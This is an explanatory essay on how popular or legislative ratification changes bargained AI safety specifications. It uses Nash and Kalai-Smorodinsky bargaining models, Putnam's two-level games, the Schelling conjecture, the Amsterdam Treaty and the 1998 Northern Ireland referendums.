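# Putting bargained AI rules to a vote: what referendums on negotiated settlements show

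## Bargaining, ratification and AI safety specifications

If a few parties bargain over the rules for an AI system, what does a later vote by everyone else add, and what can it spoil? Politicians have had to answer a similar question when a small group of leaders has negotiated a peace agreement in private and then put it to a vote among people who took no part. Voters approved Northern Ireland's Good Friday Agreement in 1998, and Colombian voters rejected a peace deal between their government and the FARC guerrillas in 2016.

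A negotiated settlement is an agreement that a limited number of parties reach by bargaining on behalf of others. Ratification is the approval of a finished settlement by a body that did not bargain it, where that approval is required for the settlement to take effect. Citizens, members or users vote directly in popular ratification and through their elected representatives in legislative ratification. Consulting users on a rule that a company will adopt regardless of their answers is not ratification, however many of them reply.

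CalMatters' *OpenAI, childrens’ advocates join forces on California initiative to protect kids* (2026) describes a negotiated AI measure intended for a popular vote. OpenAI and the children's safety group Common Sense Media had each planned a California ballot measure on chatbots, and each measure had a clause under which the one with more Yes votes would win. OpenAI's text largely repeated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would also have banned children from using some AI systems. In January 2026 the two merged their proposals. The joint text required developers to estimate users' ages, required independent audits for risks to children, and banned advertising aimed at children. It left out Common Sense Media's earlier ban on minors using chatbots capable of sexually explicit talk. The measure still needed 546,651 signatures to reach the November ballot, and then voters' approval.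 Steve Padilla, a state senator who had carried an earlier chatbot law, welcomed the merger but thought lawmakers and the governor should handle the matter.

### Consent and authorisation

A bargained rule can draw authority from the consent of the bargainers. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, a survey of bargaining theory, notes that an agreement needs every negotiator's consent, so any one of them can block it. A party that signs when it could have refused has little ground for complaint afterwards.

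The rule can also draw authority from authorisation by the governed, meaning that the people who will live under it have approved it, directly or through representatives. Most of them took no part in the bargaining, and the standard theory of bargaining leaves them out too. Its founding paper, Nash's *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), considers two people, neither of whom can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. When a deal sets the rules of a widely used AI system, the third parties it affects are nearly everybody.

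There is a serious argument that a good bargain protects the public. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, imagine two groups, each willing to expose the public to some risk for the sake of its own goals. A danger to the whole public would hurt both groups, so public safety counts in both groups' interests when they govern a system together. Such a system would probably take fewer reckless gambles than one governed by either group alone.

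The argument holds for risks that the bargainers share with everyone else, but it is much weaker for costs that fall only on outsiders. Critch and Krueger themselves list collusion among the pitfalls of joint governance, because institutions that collaborate may gain too much power relative to the public. For instance, a developer might welcome expensive audits that its smaller rivals cannot afford, and a safety group would have no particular reason to object.

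Outsiders may also want something that no bargainer would propose. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone a system affects as a stakeholder, including the public at large, and observe that a few decision-makers now make many of the consequential design choices. The first collective decision on their list is whether anyone should build and deploy an AI system for a given use at all. Parties bargaining over how a system should behave have usually settled that question already.

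A prompt in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) instructs a language model to list everyone involved in a situation, simulate a negotiation among them, and work out what each would agree to if consulted. The model may well predict their answers correctly, but those people have not actually consented to anything. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, describes disagreement among people about how AI should behave as a fundamentally unsolvable problem. It notes that many human institutions use voting to live with such disagreement, and leaves the equivalent for AI to future work.

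### Why a safety specification needs somebody's preferences

One strand of AI safety research would give voters an unusually exact text to vote on. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving AI systems quantitative guarantees built from three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification is a precise, machine-checkable statement of what the system may and may not bring about. A verifier is a procedure that proves the system meets the specification in the modelled world, or bounds the probability that it fails to.

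One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The world model relates molecular structures to disease. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen and accept those that serve human health. For each sequence, the system must verify that the risk of harmful use stays below a conservative bound.

Somebody has to choose the bound. A lower bound blocks more dangerous orders but also more useful research, and no proof can settle how much research is worth losing to block those orders. Words such as "harm" raise the same difficulty because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, people sometimes dispute whether anyone has been harmed. The verifier guarantees only that the system meets the specification it is given, so if that specification reflects one company's appetite for risk, the proof shows only that the system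 stays within it.

Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, a guaranteed safe system must have a specification that encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk. These criteria should ideally come from "collective deliberation", but the definition leaves open who deliberates and how. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a formal specification makes democratic oversight easier, because regulators and outside observers can inspect it and challenge its assumptions. They also expect it to help parties who distrust each other, because each can check the proof for itself. They credit the successful ratification of several nuclear treaties largely to the parties' ability to verify each other's conduct.

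Verification of that kind can reassure people that a system obeys a rule, but it doesn't establish whether they accept the rule. It also leaves open which part of a specification a vote could sensibly cover, since few voters can read probabilistic logic.

### The Nash bargaining solution

When several stakeholders want different specifications, their preferences have to be combined into a single specification. Formal aggregation does this with a mathematical rule. Bachmann and colleagues look to voting theory for such rules. Other rules come from bargaining theory, and the best known of those is Nash's.

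A bargaining problem has two ingredients. One is the set of payoffs that the possible agreements would give to the bargainers. The other is the disagreement point, which is what each bargainer gets if no deal takes effect. Write u₁, u₂ and so on for the payoffs under a deal, and d₁, d₂ and so on for the disagreement payoffs. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the gains:

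(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂) × … × (uₙ − dₙ)

subject to nobody doing worse than at the disagreement point. A product rewards balance. If one party gains almost nothing, the whole product is close to zero, however well the others do.

Nash did not simply propose the formula. He laid down conditions that a reasonable solution should meet and proved, for two bargainers, that only this formula meets them all. In the form in which Kıbrıs states them, there are four:

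- The solution wastes nothing: no other deal would make one party better off without hurting another.
- If the problem looks the same from both sides, both parties get the same payoff.
- Measuring a party's payoff on a different scale does not change the deal.
- If some options disappear but the chosen deal remains available, it remains the chosen deal.

The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that disagreement gives each party 0 and the deal with the largest product gives each party 1. No feasible deal can then have payoffs that sum to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, but 1 is the maximum. All the feasible deals therefore lie on or below the line u₁ + u₂ = 2, so a square that is symmetric between the parties and has one side on that line can contain them all. If every deal in the square were available, the first two conditions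 would pick (1, 1). Since (1, 1) is still available when the options shrink to the feasible deals, the last condition keeps it as the solution.

Kıbrıs distinguishes two uses of a bargaining rule. Nash meant his to describe what rational bargainers will agree on, but it can also be read as an impartial arbitrator's recommendation. A procedure that computes a safety specification from stakeholders' preferences uses the rule in this second way. The rule offers fairness only among the parties whose payoffs appear in the product it maximizes. Nash interpreted its symmetry condition as equal bargaining skill.

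There are several formulas, and someone has to choose among them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes two alternatives to Nash's. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, and the egalitarian solution makes the smallest gain as large as possible. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) finds that neither the Nash nor the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is consistent with rationality when used as a rule for ranking lotteries on a group's behalf. People can therefore object to the formula as well as to the specification it produces.

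### A developer and a safety group

A small example illustrates the effects of a vote. A developer and a safety group bargain over the strictness of a specification, x, which runs from 0 (it forbids nothing) to 1 (it is as restrictive as anyone has proposed). One can think of x as a ceiling on risk, with a higher x meaning a lower ceiling.

The developer's payoff is 1 − x, so any increase in the specification's strictness, x, lowers it by the same amount. The safety group's payoff is x. If they fail to agree, the developer gets 0.4, perhaps because it can still sell its system, but to warier customers and with hostile legislation on the way. The safety group gets 0 because no binding rule exists. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real company's position.

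The developer's gain from a deal is (1 − x) − 0.4, or 0.6 − x, and the safety group's gain is x. Both therefore prefer a deal to no deal at any strictness x between 0 and 0.6, and they bargain over where in that range to settle. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, (0.6 − x)·x.

| Strictness x | Developer's payoff | Safety group's payoff | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
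| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |

Setting the derivative, 0.6 − 2x, to zero gives a maximum at x = 0.3, where each party gains 0.3 over its disagreement payoff. The problem is symmetric in the parties' gains, so the Kalai-Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions also give 0.3, and the answer in this case does not depend on choosing Nash's formula.

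The Nash solution depends on the disagreement point, which is what each side gets if talks fail. Kıbrıs describes a negotiation between the European Union and a candidate country over a tariff t, with payoffs of 1 − t and t from a deal and nothing for either side without one. The Nash solution there is one half. The developer and the safety group have the same payoffs from a deal. The only difference is that the developer would get 0.4 without one, which lowers the result from 0.5 to 0.3. If the developer could persuade whoever runs the calculation that it would get 0.6 without a deal, the result would fall to 0.2. Nash assumed that each bargainer fully knows the other's preferences, but that can't be assumed when a procedure relies on what stakeholders report about themselves.

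Fear of ending up without a deal also weakens a party's bargaining position. When Kıbrıs makes the candidate country averse to risk, by changing its payoff from t to the square root of t, the tariff it obtains drops from one half to one third. The same change to the safety group's payoff in the example would lower the rule's strictness from 0.3 to 0.2. The group would accept a looser rule because it feared ending up with none, and that rule would apply to everyone who lives with the system.

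With the initial payoffs, the two parties sign a deal at 0.3. Each prefers this to no deal, and neither could do better without the other doing worse. Both bargainers have therefore consented to the specification, but nobody else has approved it yet.

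## How the need for ratification changes a bargain

A negotiator whose deal needs approval from people outside the talks has to satisfy them as well as the other side. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, called this a two-level game, in which negotiators bargain with each other to reach a tentative agreement and each also bargains with the people back home who must ratify it. Robert Strauss, who led the American side in the trade talks of the late 1970s, recalled spending as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and Congress as with foreign governments.

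The two levels depend on each other because every side must ratify the same text. If legislators change a clause, they in effect reject the deal, unless all the other parties accept the change. Ratifiers therefore vote yes or no on a finished agreement. Putnam defined a side's win-set as all the agreements that would win the necessary majority in such a vote. In the example of the developer and the safety group, if voters would approve any specification at least as strict as 0.2, the win-set runs from x = 0.2 upwards.

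A deal has to fall within every party's win-set, so larger win-sets make agreement more likely. Before the Falklands War of 1982, British and Argentine negotiators reached several tentative agreements that one government or the other then rejected for domestic political reasons. Putnam thought war became almost inevitable once it was clear that the two countries' win-sets did not overlap.

The size of a win-set depends partly on the voting rule. A two-thirds requirement will almost certainly leave fewer acceptable deals than a simple majority. In the United States, where treaties need two-thirds of the Senate, 34 of the 100 senators can block one. The size of a win-set also depends on who takes part. Public controversy often draws in people who worry less about ending up with no agreement, which shrinks the win-set. Putnam gives this as one reason diplomats value secrecy. Woodrow Wilson instead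 toured the United States in 1919 to rally public support for the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it.

A divided public can leave negotiators more room than a united one. Suppose there are two possible deals, A and B, and 45 per cent of voters would accept only A, 45 per cent only B, and 10 per cent would accept either rather than have no deal. Each deal would pass with 55 per cent, so the negotiator can agree to whichever one the other side prefers. If 90 per cent would accept only A and 10 per cent would accept either, B cannot pass, so the negotiator cannot offer it in return for concessions.

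### Deals that negotiators cannot deliver

Putnam calls it voluntary defection when a government signs a deal and then breaks it because it gains by cheating. The defection is involuntary when the government wants to keep its word but its parliament or voters refuse. For example, in the Kennedy Round of trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish the American Selling Price, a way of valuing imports, but Congress did not ratify the change. *In View of Ratification* (Hug and König, 2002) uses the same term for the failures during ratification of the EU's Maastricht Treaty, and cites Irish voters' rejection of the Nice Treaty in June 2001 as a sign that governments had forgotten the lesson.

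The distinction matters because the two kinds of defection need different remedies. Parties who expect to deal with each other again have good reason not to cheat, but that expectation does not make a parliament vote Yes. The other side can find it hard to tell which kind of defection has occurred, and a negotiator who has changed his mind may blame his voters.

Doubt about whether one side will ratify a deal also makes the deal worth less to the other side, which will ask for more in return and may pretend to have doubts in order to get it. Failed votes depend on this uncertainty because, as Putnam notes, negotiators who knew exactly which deals would pass would never submit one that would fail.

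### The Schelling conjecture

A negotiator can sometimes benefit from opposition at home. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that the power to bind oneself is a form of bargaining power. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $20,000 for a house, and the seller knows it. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. At $17,000 he would gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so he would walk away, as he would at any price above $16,000. If the seller can see all this, she has to take $16,000 or keep the house.

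Ratifiers who are hard to please can commit a negotiator to a position, as the bet does. Schelling's example was the American government negotiating under a law that Congress will not be back in time to change. Its partners know that it cannot concede, so they have to. Schelling repeated the passage in his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*. Political scientists now use the name "Schelling conjecture" for the general idea that a negotiator gets a better deal when the people who must approve it are harder to satisfy than the negotiator is. During the Panama Canal negotiations, the American Secretary of State told the Panamanians several times that any treaty had to be acceptable to at least 67 senators.

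Schelling named several weak points in this device. The seller could find the person who took the bet and pay him a modest sum to call it off. A bet with many people would be harder to undo, because somebody would have to bring all of them into the negotiation. Voters are hard to buy off for the same reason, although a campaign can still change their minds. A party that has no public of its own may also insist on secret talks, so that the other side's public cannot limit what its negotiator concedes.

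The more serious danger is deadlock. In Putnam's example, two sides divide a fixed amount, and each side's ratifiers have a minimum they will accept. If one side's ratifiers raise their minimum, the remaining possible deals are better for that side. If they raise it past the most that the other side's ratifiers will concede, no deal is possible.

A negotiator would like the other side to believe that the deal on the table is sure to be ratified and that one slightly more generous to them would fail. Before the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Jimmy Carter persuaded the German chancellor that he could not lift price controls on American oil at once but could do it by 1981. Such claims are easy to make and hard to check. Putnam found that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged politics in each other's countries.

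### When the conjecture holds

Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a smaller win-set can rule out deals a negotiator would have liked as well as deals she would have hated, so it doesn't obviously help her. Several researchers have built mathematical models to find out when it does.

Hug and König sum up about a decade of this work, including papers by Keisuke Iida, Jongryn Mo, and Helen Milner and Peter Rosendorff. A constraint at home generally helps the side that has it when the other side knows only roughly how tight it is. In a 1997 model by Milner and Rosendorff, a legislature more hawkish than its government helps the government unless the two are too far apart, in which case the deal reflects the legislature's wishes more than the government's. Thomas Hammond and Brandon Prins worked through every arrangement of preferences in a simple model with full information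 and concluded that a ratification requirement could help or hurt, depending on the arrangement.

A group can also win a larger share of the gains by requiring a supermajority to ratify the deal its agent negotiates, as Haller and Holden (1997) show in *Ratification Requirement and Bargaining Power*. But it then risks having a minority reject a deal that would have benefited the group. Sethi and Yoo, in *Group bargaining*, find that a group's share rises with its ratification threshold and does not depend on its size. In their model a higher threshold also makes the division within the group more equal, presumably because the deal has to offer something to members whom a simple majority could ignore.

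Some results seem to contradict the conjecture, and Humphreys traces two of them to particular assumptions. Mo found that a tighter veto at home could hurt a negotiator, but in his model domestic rivals may take over the negotiation. Ahmer Tarar found that constraints helped presidents and could harm prime ministers. In his model, ratifiers receive a payoff if they refuse to ratify, so they don't need a deal. He also assumes that prime ministers care about what their own constituency gets, while presidents care about the whole country.

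In most of these models, ratifiers vote for a deal if they prefer it to the status quo. They affect the outcome only if they prefer the status quo to the deal the negotiators would otherwise sign. In Humphreys's model, ratifiers also consider later offers. Two negotiators take turns making offers, a deal takes effect only if the other negotiator and the ratifier both accept it, and bargaining continues after a rejection. Everyone prefers any deal to none, so a ratifier who compared offers only with the status quo would approve any of them. But a ratifier who looks ahead can reject an offer and wait for the next, and the negotiators have to allow for that.

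How much a ratifier helps the home negotiator depends on how patient each party is. Suppose two negotiators are splitting a dollar, and the ratifier receives a small cut of whatever the home negotiator wins. Each negotiator values a dollar received one round later at 90 cents, while the ratifier values it at 99 cents. If the other side makes the opening offer, Humphreys' formulas give the home negotiator about 47 cents without a ratifier and about 91 cents, before the cut, with one. She gets more because the other side is in effect bargaining with the more patient ratifier. A ratifier that gets no cut has no reason to hold out, so it doesn't change the outcome.

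Negotiations usually cover more than one issue, and Humphreys finds that the effect of ratification depends on which issues divide the ratifiers from their own negotiator. The negotiator gains when they are more extreme than she is on the point in dispute with the other side. She loses ground when they differ from her on something the two negotiators agree about, because the other side can then satisfy them without giving her anything she wants. For example, if the safety group's members also wanted free access to the developer's system, the developer could offer them that and concede less on strictness. Ratification can also leave both negotiators worse off. In one of Humphreys' examples, two impatient negotiators face a patient ratifier, and one of them has to add a concession for the ratifier that the other negotiator dislikes.

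A legislature that can send a deal back several times fits Humphreys' model of a ratifier fairly well, but voters in a referendum fit it only if they expect a No vote to bring a better offer.

### The Amsterdam Treaty as a test

Hug and König looked for these effects in the negotiations over the EU's Amsterdam Treaty of 1997. Officials had prepared an ambitious draft, and the 15 governments then bargained mainly over which of its 79 issues to drop. For each issue, Hug and König placed every government on a scale from 0 (no further integration) to 1 (the integrationist proposal), using tables that a European Parliament task force had compiled. They used the voting rule and the parties' seats in each national parliament to identify the party whose votes would decide ratification there. They inferred that party's views from its sympathisers' answers to a large EU survey in spring 1997.

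Seven governments, including those of Britain, France and Germany, had positions closer to the status quo than to the full draft. Since the treaty needed unanimity, that draft could not have passed. The negotiators dropped 39 issues, after which, on Hug and König's measure, every government preferred the treaty to the status quo. The cuts were heaviest where most governments objected. On new policies, such as energy and tourism, 14 of the 15 governments preferred the status quo, and the negotiators dropped eight of the nine issues.

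Hug and König measured each government's gain by how much closer the final treaty was to its position than the draft had been. On average, a government gained 5.7 points for each policy area in which only its parliament preferred the status quo, 5.9 points where only the government did, and 11.6 points where both did. Denmark and Germany had fairly similar preferences overall, but Denmark gained about twice as much. Danish law required approval by five-sixths of parliament or, failing that, by referendum. The party that Hug and König identified as decisive was sceptical on six of the nine survey questions in Denmark and on one in Germany.

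This is modest support for the conjecture. The study covered only 15 countries, and one of the effects is partly built into the measure, because dropping an issue automatically moves the treaty towards any government that opposed it. The effect of parliament alone is better evidence, but governments with sceptical parliaments may themselves have been more sceptical than the coding shows. Hug and König also had no data on how much anyone cared about each issue, so they counted all 79 equally.

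Negotiators made the treaty easier to ratify by removing the parts people disputed, and that reduction in scope matters as much as who gained from the treaty. Negotiators of an AI specification could likewise leave out the clauses that divide voters most, even if those clauses matter most for safety.

### When the bargainers know what voters will accept

The deal between the developer and the safety group shows how a win-set affects the calculation. The example below uses invented numbers and is not a published result. It assumes that both parties are risk-neutral (they care only about their average payoff) and know exactly what voters will accept. A single electorate votes on the deal, whereas in Putnam's account each side has its own ratifiers.

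Without a vote, the Nash solution is a strictness of x = 0.3, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, (0.6 − x)·x. If voters will approve only x ≥ 0.2, the solution stays at 0.3 because that deal meets their condition. If they insist on x ≥ 0.45, the solution moves to 0.45, the least strict deal they will accept, because the product falls as x rises above 0.3. The safety group's gain then rises from 0.3 to 0.45, and the developer's falls from 0.3 to 0.15. If voters insist on x ≥ 0.65, there is no deal, because the developer prefers no deal to any strictness above 0.6.

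An arbitrator who ignored the vote would recommend 0.3 in all three cases, and in two of them the voters would reject it.

The safety group gains from the 0.45 limit because the voters happen to share its preferences. If the voters refused anything stricter than 0.25, perhaps because they cared more about cheap and capable systems, the Nash solution would fall to 0.25 and the developer would gain instead.

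The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution responds differently. It gives each party the same fraction of its largest possible gain, which is the most that party could gain from any available deal that leaves the other no worse off than at the disagreement point. Without a vote, each party's largest gain is 0.6, which the developer gets at x = 0 and the group at x = 0.6. The solution is x = 0.3, where each receives half of its largest gain.

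Now let voters require x ≥ 0.2. The developer can no longer hope for anything better than x = 0.2, where it gains 0.4. The group's largest gain is still 0.6. Equal fractions mean

(0.6 − x) / 0.4 = x / 0.6

which gives 0.36 − 0.6x = 0.4x, so x = 0.36. Each party receives 60 per cent of its largest gain, and the specification is stricter even though voters would have been content with 0.3.

| Voters accept | Nash solution | Kalai-Smorodinsky solution |
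|---|---|---|
| any deal | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| x ≥ 0.2 | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| x ≥ 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| x ≥ 0.65 | no deal | no deal |

The difference comes from the last of Nash's four conditions, on disappearing options, which theorists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Kalai and Smorodinsky replaced it with a requirement that a party should never lose when new options improve its prospects and leave the other party's best possible gain unchanged. Under their solution, the deals that voters rule out still matter because each party's concessions are measured against them.

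The choice between these conditions determines whether ratifiers can affect a deal they would have approved anyway. They can't under the Nash solution, but they can under the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. They can in Humphreys' model too, but there their influence comes from being willing to wait.

### When the vote is uncertain

Negotiators rarely know what voters will do. Suppose the developer and the safety group both believe that stricter specifications are more popular, and that voters will approve a deal at x with probability p(x) = x + 0.4. A deal at 0.3 then has a 70 per cent chance of passing, and a deal at 0.6 is certain to pass. If voters say No, both parties return to the disagreement point.

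The developer gets 1 − x if the vote succeeds and 0.4 if it fails, so its expected payoff is

p(x)·(1 − x) + (1 − p(x))·0.4 = 0.4 + p(x)·(0.6 − x)

Its expected gain is therefore p(x)·(0.6 − x), and the safety group's is p(x)·x. Multiplying them gives the new Nash product:

p(x)²·(0.6 − x)·x

The maximum is where the derivative of the logarithm is zero:

2/(x + 0.4) − 1/(0.6 − x) + 1/x = 0

Clearing the fractions leaves −4x² + x + 0.24 = 0. Its only positive solution is x = (1 + 2.2)/8 = 0.4.

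| Strictness x | Chance of approval | Developer's expected gain | Safety group's expected gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.051 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.041 |

The need for a vote makes the specification a third stricter, but the safety group's expected gain rises only from 0.30 to 0.32, because voters reject the deal one time in five, leaving the group with nothing. The developer's expected gain falls from 0.30 to 0.16. Their combined expected gain falls by 0.12, or a fifth. The developer would therefore have good reason to oppose a ratification requirement, and the safety group would have only a weak reason to ask for one.

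Ratification changes the deal because the probability of approval, p, depends on the deal's content. If voters had a 70 per cent chance of approving any specification, however strict, p would be constant. Both sides' expected gains would shrink in the same proportion, and the Nash solution would stay at 0.3. A vote decided by the government's popularity, for example, puts the deal at risk without improving it.

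Before the vote, all three formulas gave 0.3, but now their results differ. The egalitarian solution stays at 0.3, because both gains are multiplied by the same p and are equal only where 0.6 − x = x. It therefore accepts a 30 per cent chance of rejection. Very loose specifications would probably fail, so the developer's largest expected gain is only 0.25, at x = 0.1, and this raises the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to about 0.42. People who would not have cared which formula a procedure used now have a reason to argue about it.

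Relaxing the assumptions changes the size of the effect more than its direction. A risk-averse safety group with a payoff of √x would have settled for x = 0.2 without a vote. With the uncertain vote, the Nash solution is about 0.35, so the vote offsets most of the effect of the group's risk aversion.

The assumption that the parties share the same beliefs is more doubtful. Suppose the developer expects a well-funded campaign to win 80 per cent of the time however strict the rule is, while the safety group still believes in p(x) = x + 0.4. If each party's gain is calculated from its own belief, the product becomes 0.8·(x + 0.4)·(0.6 − x)·x, and the strictness that maximizes it falls from 0.4 to about 0.36. If the procedure uses whatever belief the developer reports, the developer gets the looser rule even if that belief is wrong or insincere.

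## Who has to approve: Northern Ireland in 1998

The calculations so far assumed a single electorate. In practice, somebody has to decide whose votes count, whether to count them together or by group, and what share is enough for approval. In Northern Ireland, the legal test for ratifying the Good Friday Agreement differed from the test politicians applied to the result.

Unionists, most of them Protestant, want Northern Ireland to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists, most of them Catholic, want a united Ireland. By 1998 thirty years of violence had killed more than 3,200 people. On 10 April that year the British and Irish governments and eight Northern Irish parties reached an agreement. It kept Northern Ireland in the United Kingdom unless a majority there decided otherwise, gave it an assembly in which the two communities would share power, and created a council to link that assembly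 with the Irish parliament.

### Sufficient consensus in the talks

PA-X, a database of peace agreements, holds the documents that governed the talks. In *Ground Rules for Substantive All-Party Negotiations*, the two governments required every decision to have the support of "a clear majority in both the unionist and nationalist communities". The *Rules of Procedure* (1996) made this a test the chairman could apply.

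The parties first had to try for unanimity. If they failed, the chairman could look for a compromise, invite them to set up a working group or, with their consent, refer the question to experts. If they still disagreed, he could propose that the talks move on because the proposal had "sufficient consensus". That required the parties supporting it to meet three conditions:

- They had together won a majority of the valid votes in the elections of 30 May 1996.
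- They represented a majority of the unionist community and a majority of the nationalist community.
- They made up a majority of the parties at the talks.

Both governments also had to endorse the proposal, unless it concerned only Northern Ireland's internal government.

The first condition stopped a group of tiny parties from carrying a proposal, the second gave each community a veto without giving one to every party, and the third stopped the two largest parties from settling everything between themselves. When the parties agreed after 16 months to start substantive talks, Sinn Féin, the political wing of the Irish Republican Army (IRA), voted against part of the procedural motion. The motion still passed because the main nationalist party, the SDLP, and the main unionist party, the Ulster Unionists, both backed it, as The Irish Times reported in *Parties agree finally to talks process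 after 16 months of wrangling*.

The Agreement included a similar rule. The SDLP wanted the new assembly to take sensitive decisions by "parallel consent", meaning a majority of its members that included majorities of both the unionists and the nationalists. The Ulster Unionists and the cross-community Alliance Party both had difficulties with this. According to Conciliation Resources (1999), a peacebuilding organisation, the SDLP resolved the dispute only in the final week, by proposing that the assembly elect its First and Deputy First Ministers jointly by parallel consent.

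The negotiators therefore needed both communities before the referendum, and the assembly would need both after it. The referendum had no such rule.

### Two referendums with different questions

Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland voted on 22 May 1998. Northern Irish voters were asked whether they supported the Agreement reached at the talks, and voters in the Republic were asked whether they approved a bill to amend their constitution, which had claimed Northern Ireland since 1937. The results below come from *The 1998 Referendums*, a page on ARK, a Northern Irish research site. The last row also takes into account the size of each electorate.

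| | Northern Ireland | Republic of Ireland |
|---|---|---|
| Turnout | 81.1% | 55.6% |
| Yes | 676,966 (71.1%) | 1,442,583 (94.4%) |
| No | 274,879 (28.9%) | 85,748 (5.6%) |
| Yes votes as a share of the electorate | 57.6% | 52.5% |

The electorates of Northern Ireland and the Republic each had to approve the Agreement separately. If officials had pooled the ballots, the Republic's Yes votes would have carried it with 58 per cent even if every voter in Northern Ireland had voted No.

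Inside Northern Ireland a simple majority was enough. But supporters thought they needed much more, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Northern Ireland Vote Embraces Peace Accord*. David Trimble, the Ulster Unionist leader, was aiming for 70 per cent, to show that people on both sides wanted the deal. After the count he told the Canadian magazine Maclean's (1998) that his side had needed a majority in both communities and now had it.

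He could not know that for certain, because officials had counted all of Northern Ireland's ballots together, and ballot papers do not record a voter's religion or politics.

### How many unionists voted Yes?

By the usual estimates, 96 or 97 per cent of nationalists and between 51 and 53 per cent of unionists voted Yes. Melaugh and McKenna give these figures in *Results of the Referenda in Northern Ireland and Republic of Ireland* and note that both campaigns claimed to have won most unionists. Amaral's doctoral thesis, *Negotiations with Peace Settlement Referendums* (2016), uses the same estimates.

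In an exit poll for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, 99 per cent of Catholics and 51 per cent of Protestants said they had voted Yes. The margin of error was 2.5 points for the whole sample and would have been about 3.5 points for Protestants if they made up half of it, so the poll cannot show whether a majority of Protestants voted Yes. It also put the overall Yes vote at 73 per cent, two points above the actual result.

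The answer also depends on who counts as a unionist. The political scientist Richard Sinnott analysed the same poll in The Irish Times' *Historic day blemished by low poll*. The Yes share was 55 per cent among people who called themselves unionists, 52 per cent among supporters of pro-Union parties, 51 per cent among Protestants, and 48 per cent among people who called themselves either unionists or loyalists. Sinnott concluded that the figures gave no basis for claiming a unionist majority against the Agreement. They give only a weak basis for claiming a majority in favour.

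Another method starts from the overall result. Sydney Elliott, a political scientist at Queen's University in Belfast, told Maclean's that only three or four per cent of nationalists had voted No, and that nationalists had cast roughly 40 per cent of the votes in the previous three elections. If 96.5 per cent of nationalists voted Yes, everyone else's Yes share follows from the total of 71.1 per cent. It is sensitive to the assumption about how many of the voters were nationalists:

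| Nationalists' share of voters | Yes share among everyone else |
|---|---|
| 35% | 57% |
| 40% | 54% |
| 45% | 50% |

"Everyone else" includes people who belong to neither community. If they made up 8 per cent of voters and nine in ten of them voted Yes, and nationalists made up 40 per cent, the estimated unionist Yes share falls from 54 to just under 49 per cent.

Election results are also a poor guide to who voted in the referendum. About 130,000 more people voted in it than in the assembly election a month later, and nobody can assign these extra voters to a community from their party vote, as From the Heart of Europe's *The 1998 referendum* points out. In North Down, a mainly unionist area, turnout was 80 per cent in May and 59 per cent in June. The estimate of 51 to 53 per cent is reasonable on this evidence, but its narrow range makes it look more precise than it is.

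The uncertainty hardly mattered under the legal rule. About 201,000 people would have had to switch from Yes to No to defeat the Agreement. If the law had also required a unionist majority, between 6,000 and 17,000 unionists switching would have been enough, assuming unionists were 60 per cent of voters.

### The case for separate majorities

A concurrent majority rule requires each of several groups to approve separately. The Belfast think tank Democratic Dialogue argued for something close to this in *Making 'consent' mutual* (1997), some months before the Agreement. Since 1973 British law had allowed Northern Ireland to leave the United Kingdom only with the consent of a majority of its people. The think tank noted that this "consent principle" contradicted the rule in the talks, where a new institution needed majorities in both communities. Under the consent principle, one community with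 enough votes could decide which state everyone would live in.

The objection to a simple majority was that in a society divided into two blocs the larger one would always win, so the result would only show which bloc was larger. Northern Ireland had held such a vote in 1973, on whether to stay in the United Kingdom. Nationalists boycotted it almost completely, and it did not settle the question. The law provided for a repeat every ten years, but the government never held one.

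A simple majority could also have carried the 1998 deal with little unionist support. If nationalists were 40 per cent of voters and 97 per cent of them voted Yes, the Agreement needed the votes of only 19 per cent of everyone else. Democratic Dialogue had foreseen that a small liberal Protestant minority, voting with nearly all Catholics, would be enough to win. A settlement that four in five unionists had rejected would have been lawful, but it would have needed unionist politicians to run its institutions. The political scientist O'Leary described the actual outcome in *The Nature of the British-Irish Agreement* as a pact that most of the leaders and most of the led had endorsed. He suspected it was the first power-sharing pact between communities to win approval in a referendum straight away.

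To secure a majority in each community, Democratic Dialogue proposed a single threshold of about 70 per cent rather than separate counts. Separate counts would need a register of who belongs to which community, which it thought undesirable. It also worried that writing "two communities" into the constitution would harden the division and leave out people who identify with neither.

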